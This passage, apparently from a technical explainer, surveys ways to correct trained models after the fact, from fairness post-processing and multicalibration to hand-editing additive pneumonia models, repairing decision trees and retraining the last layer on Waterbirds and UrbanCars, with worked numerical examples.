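Their clearest case is the bias-score method applied to gender. Before the edit, the model recognised 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men. Afterwards it recognised 99.8% and 99.5%, which is nearly perfect equal opportunity, but it achieved this by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. Judging by these rates, the edit fixed about 1,450 predictions and broke about 3,400.

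A dashboard that also tracked missed students might not have flagged the problem. The gap between women and men on that measure shrank too, from 15.5 points to 10.3, because the rate rose more for men than for women, another case of levelling down.

The charge seems fair for this case, but the study gives weaker support for applying it to outside correction in general. The study covers only one college, and the researchers expect the patterns to recur elsewhere but not the exact numbers. They had no production data to compare with their substitute model's predictions. They also had no record of which students had received help, so some of the recorded successes may be students who would have dropped out without an adviser's help.

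How they implemented the methods matters more. In their code, they chose to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. They also adapted conformal prediction from its use in making a model's stated confidence equally reliable in every group, and they chose the target of 50%. A target of 80% would have flagged about a fifth of each group, within the 8% to 25% that they consider realistic for advisers. None of the six methods was the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues, although the college had everything that method requires.

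The study is good evidence that a college can install a published correction and make things worse without noticing, but weaker evidence that a careful correction from outside must fail. McConvey and colleagues put more hope in contracts that give colleges regular audits and the right to have a model retrained.

### Searching for the groups instead of listing them

All six corrections require someone to name an attribute in advance, and they handle one attribute at a time. If the errors are concentrated among older international women in one programme, correcting for age and gender separately may miss them. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), experiments with a leading method for correcting many groups at once used at most three attributes, which gave about 14 to 28 combinations.

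Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, proposed training a second model to look for the groups. Their requirement is that, for every test c in some large collection,

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

Here f(x) is the score for input x, y(x) is the true label (1 or 0), and α is the permitted error. In the simplest kind of test, c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. If a tenth of all people belong to the group and their scores average 0.2 too high, the result is 0.02, which fails if α is 0.01. Reversing the sign of c tests for scores that are too low.

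Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the classifier's scores and a fairly small set of labelled examples:

1. Divide the inputs into those that the original classifier calls positive and those that it calls negative.
2. Train a simple model, the auditor, to predict the error f(x) − y(x) from the input. Do this for all the inputs together and for each half separately.
3. Pick the auditor whose predictions h(x) line up best with the actual errors. If the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is no more than α, stop.
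4. Otherwise, multiply the scores in that part of the data by e^(−η × h(x)), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale them.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new scores, ideally using fresh examples.

Suppose an input has a score of 0.40, the auditor predicts an error of −0.5 (the score is much too low), and η is 1. Multiplying 0.40 by e^0.5 gives 0.66, while the other class's score stays at 0.60. Rescaling the two scores to add up to 1 raises the input's score to 0.52, which changes the prediction. The original classifier stays the same, and every new input passes through it and then through the stored auditors.

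### The face-image experiment

Kim and colleagues trained a network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to classify faces as female or male, then corrected it with examples from two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a is 79% male and resembles the training data. PPB is much smaller, with 855 images for the auditor and 415 for testing, but it has similar numbers of women and men, and of people with darker and lighter skin. The auditor used a compressed description of each image, produced by a separate network, and was not given anyone's race or skin colour.

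| Error rate (%) | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, all women | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| PPB, all men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Mistakes on dark-skinned women in PPB fell from about 35 to 11. The images the auditor scored highest were all of women in the first round and all of dark-skinned women in the second, even though nobody had specified that group. Retraining the last two layers worked better on PPB with the full set of examples, but it requires access to the network and lost its advantage with fewer examples.

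The correction also more than quadrupled the error rate for men on LFW+a, and because men are the large majority in that dataset, this cancelled most of the gain. The rates imply about 170 fewer mistakes on women and about 135 more on men. Overall error would then have fallen from 5.4% to 4.9%, but the paper gives 4.1%, which doesn't match its own figures for the groups. Women and men are also the two classes being predicted, so the shift in errors from women to men is partly what a simple change of cut-off would produce.

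This sits awkwardly with what Kim and colleagues call the "do-no-harm" property. They prove that, for any sufficiently large group that the auditor checks,

error after ≤ 3 × error before + 4β

where β is a tolerance that shrinks as α does. They call the bound very pessimistic and don't expect any increase in practice. The increase for men is compatible with the bound, but a guarantee that lets a group's error rate triple is a weak one for a group that starts at 10%.

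The method also can't correct errors that the auditor is too simple to detect. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the errors of real classifiers often follow simple patterns, but one of their three case studies used partly artificial data.

### When models need this kind of correction

Multiaccuracy concerns a group's average error, which can be zero even when the group's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low, because the errors cancel out. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out by checking each score level separately. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) uses a hospital risk score as an example. In every group in a large collection, about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 should have the bad outcome, and the share should match the score at every other level too.

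The stronger guarantee takes more data, because each combination of a group and a score level needs enough examples. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) report that the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε³ for the best known methods, where ε is the permitted error, and at least as 1/ε⁴ for standard ones. Halving the permitted error therefore takes roughly 8 or 16 times as much data. Those examples usually come out of the training set, so Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask whether the correction is worth leaving the original model with less training data.

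Multicalibration post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's scores to make them better calibrated within groups, is probably unnecessary for many models. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five datasets of tabular records and measured the worst group's calibration error. Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and random forests, were usually well calibrated within groups too, and the correction hardly helped them on most of the datasets. It did help models with poorly calibrated scores. On medical-survey data, it reduced the worst group's error from 0.287 to 0.104 for naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives overconfident scores.

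Isotonic regression, a much older technique, achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.122. It replaces each score with the frequency of positives observed near that score, without using groups. On the same data, the 2018 multicalibration algorithm gave identical results for all six types of model. Presumably it performed best with all the data reserved for the correction and none left for training, in which case it was replacing the models rather than editing them.

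The correction was more useful for images and text, where the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But for a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying the simple methods first and then checking the worst group, which seems sensible because those methods need little computation.

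Later work is more favourable to the correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that some uncorrected models left little room for improvement, but concluded that correction is necessary in general. High accuracy isn't a reason to skip the check, because flexible models such as random forests often have lower overall error than a simple linear model without having less bias within groups, as *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes.

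The largest test comes from Meta, in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The method needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the badly calibrated groups itself. In each round it trains decision trees on those features and the current score, stopping when predictions on held-back data no longer improve. On 11 datasets it reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56.1%, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2018 algorithm.

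These results conflict less with those of Hansen and colleagues than they seem to. On the medical-survey and credit-card data that both teams used, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%. Its largest reduction, 93%, came from a dataset with 3.2 million records, far more than Hansen and colleagues used in any tabular test. Tax and colleagues also measure the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, which grows with the amount of data, so a large percentage reduction in that measure can correspond to a small change in the scores.

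MCGrad also ran on models in use at Meta, and in live tests it beat the existing calibration method on 24 of 27. In a separate comparison of 120 models, calibration improved for 86%, but in the worst tenth the error rose by 7.6% or more. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to engineers' mistakes, such as training and test data from different populations. A college could easily make the same mistake, for example by correcting this year's predictions with records from before a change in visa rules.

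Even a perfectly multicalibrated score wouldn't make the Ontario model miss equal shares of struggling international and domestic students, because about 84% of international students there succeed, compared with 66% of domestic students, and the impossibility results for groups with different base rates still apply. It also wouldn't do much for the students of unknown gender, who make up 0.09% of the Ontario data. Hansen and colleagues left out groups smaller than 0.5% of their data because the algorithms tend to fit noise in them. Kim and colleagues' theory covers groups of any size, but guaranteeing an error rate below 10% for one this small could take hundreds of millions of labelled records.

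## Correcting a pneumonia risk model by hand

Unlike the Ontario college, which could change only its model's outputs, a hospital whose model is simple enough to read can change a faulty rule directly. Someone still has to decide what the rule should be. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s research project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

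The project's models predicted whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of if-then rules, included a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would send asthmatic patients home without that care.

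The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly picked up the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks had learned that they couldn't see. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might rate pregnancy as protective. So the team chose logistic regression, a less accurate formula with one weight per feature. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

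### A model made of curves

Additive models are nearly as easy to read as logistic regression and often more accurate. Each feature contributes its own curve, and the model adds them up:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The log-odds of a risk p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts them back to a risk. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015, the age curve adds about −0.25 to the log-odds for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those over 85. A yes-or-no feature such as asthma has two values instead of a curve. The model also has ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a person can view as heat maps.

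On 4,352 test patients, this model had an 85.7% chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Looking through the other terms, the researchers found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

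In an invented example, an asthmatic patient's baseline and other features add up to log-odds of −2.2, and the hospital admits anyone with a risk of at least 8%.

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (as trained) | −3.0 | 4.7% | Treat at home |
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% | Admit |
| +0.5 | −1.7 | 15% | Admit |

Both edits get this patient admitted, but they differ for asthmatic patients who are otherwise healthier. Setting the term to zero changes the decision for those whose other features imply a risk between 8% and 16%. Setting it to +0.5 also admits those between 5% and 8%. Neither edit affects anyone without asthma, and the editor can work this out from the formula before testing anything.

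### Choosing a value that the data can't supply

To choose the right value, the hospital would need to know how likely asthmatic patients are to die if it sends them home. The hospital can't learn this from its records because it sent so few of these patients home, and withholding care to find out would be unethical.

Zero is the easiest value to defend for asthma, since it only removes a rule that everyone agrees is misleading. But it still implies that asthma makes no difference to risk between patients who are otherwise alike. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, so zero is probably too low. A positive value fits that view better, but the records give no basis for choosing +0.5 over +1.5. The value has to come from another source, such as a study of asthmatic patients who received ordinary care, or a clinician's estimate.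 Setting it too high would also put some patients at risk, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

The value also depends on why the pattern arose. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors suggested another reason, that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Some of that benefit might remain if the hospital sent them home, but the benefit of intensive care would not. The records don't separate the two effects.

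### GAM Changer

Caruana and colleagues showed that a person could edit such a model, but doing so meant writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors do it with a mouse. (GAM stands for generalised additive model.) The user selects part of a curve and can then:

- drag it up or down;
- replace it with a straight line between its ends;
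- make it level with the left end, the right end or the average;
- make it only rise or only fall, with the smallest change that achieves this;
- set it to zero.

After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all loaded patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else on every other feature and lists the largest differences first. The tool also logs each edit, lets the user record a reason for it, and can undo it.

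Wang and colleagues used it with a physician on the 1990s pneumonia data. Besides deleting the effect of asthma, they edited the age curve. Predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match slightly younger patients. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, lowering accuracy by 0.0004. The panel showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

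They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87. This edit is harder to judge because Caruana and colleagues had suggested that the jump might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. If doctors do, smoothing the curve hides a problem with care that the hospital might want to know about.

A second model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed several dips in the temperature curve, saying that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". The team made the curve for fast breathing rise steadily, but decided against a straight line because it would have erased a plateau typical of children with milder lung conditions. They also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the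 physician preferred false alarms to missed cases.

These edits seem medically sensible, but Wang and colleagues didn't show that they improved anyone's care. They planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital. Smoothing can't fix that model's training labels. They record which children received treatment, not which ones had sepsis, so the model may have learned doctors' habits as well as signs of the disease.

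Wang and colleagues also tried the tool with seven data scientists, who edited a loan model for about an hour each. They rated it 6.1 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. They disagreed about whether to change one pattern, in which the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because other features already covered inexperience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", which the log makes visible but doesn't prevent.

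Even an expert's explanation of a strange curve can be wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers editing a model that finds storm-cloud tops in satellite images first attributed a spike in the brightness curve to shadows, then found a different cause.

### When other features carry the same signal

Suppose the asthmatic patient in the example also has chronic lung disease, and the model's term for that disease adds −0.4. Setting the asthma term to zero gives a total of −2.6 and a risk of 6.9%, so the hospital still sends the patient home. The two conditions often occur together and led to similar care, so training can split one misleading pattern between their terms. An editor who corrects only the asthma term then leaves part of the error in the model.

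Editing every related term can overshoot. If the terms for asthma, lung disease and wheezing are each raised by 0.5, the log-odds for a patient with all three go from −2.2 (a 10% risk) to −0.7 (33%), even if the three features mostly describe the same illness.

Dropping asthma from the data before training probably makes the problem worse, because the algorithm can move the whole pattern to wheezing or lung disease, where nobody is looking for it. In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) advises keeping the troublesome feature, letting the model become as biased as it can, and only then editing that feature's term. This should gather more of the pattern in that term. GAM Changer lists the features that set the affected patients apart, which can then help the editor find the rest.

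The same signal can also appear in the terms for pairs of features. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited a model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model treated very shallow groundwater as protective, although waterlogged soil is more likely to slide. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only two of those had slid. Correcting the groundwater curve wasn't enough, because a pair term also lowered the predicted risk where shallow water and strong shaking occurred together. They redrew three curves and parts of three pair terms.

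### Why accuracy can fall

Deleting the asthma term will usually lower the pneumonia model's test score. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma received the same intensive care and mostly survived, and a model that predicts low risk for them scores well. Caruana points out in his slides that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, which the test doesn't measure.

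This argument is sound for asthma because we know why the recorded outcomes are misleading. Without such a reason, it could be used to justify almost any bad edit. The argument is less clearly sound for the earthquake model. Editing lowered that model's accuracy from 80% to 75%, correcting 56 test predictions but breaking 109, mostly by predicting slides at sites that hadn't moved. Hsiao and colleagues discuss one such site, which was close to a river and strongly shaken. The original model classified it correctly, but only because it treated that combination as lowering the risk. The edited model wrongly predicted a slide there, though for reasons that make physical sense.

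They suggest that soil type, which the model didn't include, kept such sites stable. If so, the original rule worked in Christchurch as a stand-in for soil type and might fail elsewhere. But nobody intervened to stop these sites from sliding, so the edited model really is less accurate for Christchurch. Data from another earthquake could test whether it does better elsewhere.

### Changing a decision tree as little as possible

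A decision tree is another kind of readable model. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan lasts more than ten months, and each path ends in a prediction, called a leaf. Kanamori (2022), in *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization*, describes FADE, a method that leaves the choice of edit to an algorithm. Given a tree h, it looks for an edited tree h* that solves this problem:

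minimise Γ(h, h*)

subject to Δ(h*) ≤ θ and error(h*) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(h)

Here Δ is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions (the demographic parity gap), θ is the largest gap allowed, and ε limits how much the error may grow. Γ measures how much the tree has changed, either as the share of people whose prediction changes or as the number of questions and leaves that FADE replaces or deletes.

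FADE expresses this as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For instance, a 1 or a 0 records whether a question stays in the tree. General-purpose solvers can find the best answer and prove that it is the best. Vidal and Ferry report that these solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Related techniques can compute repairs with guarantees for neural networks.

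Kanamori trained decision trees on German loan records that excluded anyone under 25, then edited the trees using everyone's records. One tree had a gap of 14.7 points between younger and older applicants. Retraining it with a fairness method changed four of its seven questions and leaves and 26% of its predictions. Editing it with FADE changed 15% of its predictions and one question, from whether the loan lasted more than 10 months to whether it lasted more than 24. Both methods reduced the gap to about 2 points or less and hardly changed accuracy.

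The averages over ten such tests, with a maximum gap of 1 point, were:

| Method | Predictions changed | Questions and leaves changed | Error on new records | Gap on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a fairness method | 25.1% | 16.2 | 29.5% | 8.2 points |
| FADE, fewest predictions changed | 9.1% | 4.9 | 31.8% | 9.5 points |
| FADE, fewest questions and leaves changed | 17.2% | 1.0 | 29.8% | 6.6 points |

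Replacing one question altered almost twice as many predictions as making about five smaller changes, so a small change to the rules can still change many decisions. The number of changed predictions probably matters more to applicants, but it is much harder to minimise. The solver took about three minutes on average to find the fewest rule changes, but never finished within five hours when minimising changed predictions, even though the trees were at most four questions deep. The table shows the best trees it had found by then.

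All of the methods kept the gap below 1 point on the records used to make the edit, but none did on new records. This isn't surprising with only 1,000 loan records. On a larger criminal-justice dataset with a looser limit of 10 points, the average gap on new records stayed within the limit.

FADE also cannot check whether a new question makes sense. In the criminal-justice trees, it replaced a question about age with one about juvenile felonies, and a question about previous offences with one about whether the charge was a felony. These changes met the limit, but a judge might reasonably ask why the number of previous offences no longer counted at that point in the tree. The edited tree still applies the same questions to everyone. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) describes a repair that gives each group its own rules, which raises the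 same legal problem as separate credit-score cut-offs.

### Corrections mined from a model's errors

*Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues, 2023) proposes correcting a model with readable rules, whether or not the model itself is readable. Each rule has the form X → δ. If an input meets the conditions X, such as "under 30 and a teacher", the rule adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the model classifies an input as positive if its score is above zero.

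Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

support = errors corrected ÷ all the model's errors of that type

confidence = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + correct predictions broken)

A rule's support is the percentage of the model's false negatives it corrects if it raises scores, or of the false positives if it lowers them. Its confidence is the percentage of the predictions it changes that become correct. If a model has 200 false negatives, and a rule corrects 18 of them while making 2 correct predictions wrong, its support is 9% (18 of 200) and its confidence is 90% (18 of 20). Any rule with a confidence above 50% corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

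For each set of conditions, the algorithm picks the δ with the highest confidence among those with enough support. It then lists every rule that meets the limits, which in the experiments were at most five conditions, at least 5% support and at least 90% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also dropped rules whose confidence fell below 70% on held-back records.

Suzuki and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering incomes, loans, telescope observations and power grids. It usually found over 100 times as many rules as three rival methods. When the original model had only 100 training examples, applying all the rules together tended to improve it more than the strongest rival, a decision tree that adjusts the model's scores. The tree tended to do better when the data had changed since training, and Suzuki and colleagues think this may be partly because its regions don't overlap.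 When several of their method's rules apply to the same case, the method averages the corrections, so the confidence of any single rule no longer describes the result.

A person can't check that many rules one by one, so Suzuki and colleagues grouped similar rules and kept up to 100 representatives. These still described the changes in the data better than the tree did in almost every case.

Careful checking would matter in a case like pneumonia, because the algorithm assumes the recorded outcomes are correct and counts a missed death as no worse than an unnecessary admission. Once a doctor has set the asthma term to zero, the model flags many asthmatic patients who survived because they received intensive care. These patients count as false positives in the records, and a rule that lowers the score for anyone with asthma would correct most of those errors. With enough asthmatic patients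 in the data, that rule could easily reach 90% confidence, and applying it would undo the doctor's edit.

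## Refitting the last layer of a bird classifier that relied on backgrounds

A doctor can correct an additive pneumonia model by looking up the term for asthma and changing it. But the last layer of a deep image classifier typically adds up a couple of thousand unnamed features, so nobody can look up the weight for "water in the background". An editor or a language-model agent could change weights one at a time and check the effect of each change. Last-layer retraining avoids that search by refitting all the layer's weights on a small set of images where the misleading pattern is absent.

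### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard test for this kind of edit is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing photo collections. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as water birds, and all other species as land birds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background:

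| Training images | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land birds | 184 | 3,498 |

A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 water birds on land. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in whichever of the four groups it classifies worst, was only 60.0%. On Waterbirds that group is usually water birds on land, which the network often misclassifies as land birds.

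Average accuracy hides the problem because it weights the groups by their size in the training set, where water birds on land make up 1.2% of the images. A classifier that got all of them wrong could still have an average accuracy of 98.8%. To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set.

According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the Waterbirds dataset also mislabels three species of land birds as water birds, which distorts worst-group figures. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

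### How the refitting works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train the network as usual on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and run held-out images through the network to get their features.
3. Balance the held-out images by keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
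4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

In the balanced images, half of the water birds are on land, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on held-out images works much better than refitting on training images. One likely reason is that the network already fits its training images almost perfectly, so they contain few mistakes to learn from. Judging by the dataset's proportions, the balanced set for Waterbirds has fewer than 150 images per group. Even with 1.2 million images, refitting took minutes on a single graphics processor.

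An invented example with two features, the bird's body and the background, shows what the new weights do. The body feature is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier predicts "water bird" when the score is above zero.

| Image | Bird | Background | Old score: 1 × bird + 2 × background | New score: 2 × bird + 0.2 × background |
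|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 (wrong) | 1.8 (right) |
| Land bird on water | −1 | +1 | 1 (wrong) | −1.8 (right) |
| Water bird on water | +1 | +1 | 3 (right) | 2.2 (right) |
| Water bird on water that looks like a land bird | −1 | +1 | 1 (right) | −1.8 (wrong) |

The edited classifier gets the first two images right but now misclassifies the last. Any last layer would misclassify either the land bird on water or the odd-looking water bird, because the two have identical features and so must get the same answer. The edit keeps the background feature but gives it a smaller weight, whereas methods that remove a concept take the information out of the features.

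The old weights may even have been better for the training images. Suppose a fifth of each kind of bird looks like the other kind. Among the training images on water, the birds that look like land birds would then be about 211 water birds (a fifth of 1,057) and about 147 land birds (four-fifths of 184), so calling them all "water bird" would be right more often than wrong. In a balanced set, land birds outnumber water birds four to one among such images, so the new weights rely on the bird instead of the background.

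In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) saw this kind of loss in an experiment that added four misleading clues, such as a coloured border, to photos of cats and dogs. Retraining the whole network to ignore the clues raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. But accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points in some groups where he had predicted no change. These losses came from pictures where the network had misread the animal itself and had got the right answer only because of the clues.

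### Results on birds and faces

Kirichenko and colleagues' original results are below. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

| Results from 2022 | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
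| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

When Alavi reran the method in 2026, worst-group accuracy again rose, from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 89.9% on CelebA. In the 2022 comparison, refitting did about as well as group DRO, a method developed by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training image.

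The small fall in average accuracy means three times as many mistakes. In 10,000 images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, mistakes would rise from about 190 to about 580. Only about 500 of those images have a mismatched background, and the refitted classifier is at least 92.9% accurate on every group, so it would make at most about 36 mistakes on them. The other 540 or more would be on birds in their usual surroundings, where the original classifier would make no more than about 190.

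Losing the background as a clue probably explains part of this. Another likely cause is that balancing the four groups also balances the two classes. Water birds make up 23% of the training images but half of the balanced set, so the new last layer predicts "water bird" more readily. But most pictures in the original mix show land birds on land.

The original classifier would make fewer errors in total on a wildlife camera that always faces the same mix of birds and backgrounds. The edit makes sense if the backgrounds will change, or if errors on the rare groups matter much more than other errors. The second reason is easy to defend on CelebA, where the original classifier got more than half of its worst group wrong.

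### Were the right features already there?

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds to check whether the frozen features already described the birds well. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half with matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
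| 95% with matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All with matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained with no mismatched images recognised the birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. It had learned the features it needed, but the background outweighed them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to several image and text tasks. It found that, after the last layer was refitted, features from standard training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to protect the worst-performing group.

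This doesn't show that the networks learned about birds from the Waterbirds training. They all started from weights trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may already have had good bird features. Izmailov and colleagues also found that the quality of the features depends heavily on the pretraining and the network design.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on artificial images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. The label depended on the lower picture, but the digit usually matched the label. When the digit matched in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had 0% accuracy in the worst group. Refitting the last layer on balanced images still gave high accuracy when the lower pictures were other digits or clothes, but not when they were cars and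 trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched digits, refitting worked well for all three kinds of picture.

The successes with digits and clothes are weaker evidence than they look. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained only on the 0s and 1s and refitted the last layer on the full images. These networks reached about 92% on the other digits and on clothes, although their initial training had not required features for either, but only 61% on cars and trucks. So for simple pictures, features learned for another purpose may be nearly good enough. The claim that standard training learns the right features is best supported for networks with good pretraining, or where the training data contain at least a few exceptions to the misleading pattern.

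### One shortcut replacing another

Waterbirds has one spurious feature, but real photographs can have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset with two, called UrbanCars, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows. The background and object vary independently, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the images.

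Li and colleagues then refitted the last layer on data balanced for the background, the object, or both. They report how far accuracy drops from its level on the training mix when a clue is unusual, and the accuracies below are calculated from those drops.

| Balanced for | Training mix | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refitted | 98% | 82–83% | 86–87% | 28–29% |
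| Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Correcting for the background made the classifier worse on cars with an unusual object, widening the object gap by a factor of 1.21 by Li and colleagues' measure. Correcting for the object widened the background gap by a factor of 1.24 on the same measure. Other methods widened the uncorrected gap far more. For example, training the whole network on a subset balanced only for the object widened the background gap from 15.4 points to 60.2.

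Balancing for both clues narrowed every gap, which Li and colleagues count as a success. But accuracy rose only for cars with both clues unusual. It fell by 8 points on the training mix, and it also fell for cars with only one unusual clue. The gaps for those cars narrowed because accuracy on the common images fell more, which is another case of levelling down.

Alavi shows that a classifier can do worse on a group even if it doesn't rely more heavily on the remaining clue. Suppose the score for "urban" is 1 × car + 1 × background + 1.5 × object. An urban car on an urban street next to a cow scores 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is right. If an editor sets the background weight to zero, the score falls to −0.5, which is wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps offset the cow. If the same car is on a forest road next to a cow, the edit raises its score from −1.5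 to −0.5, which is closer to right but still wrong.

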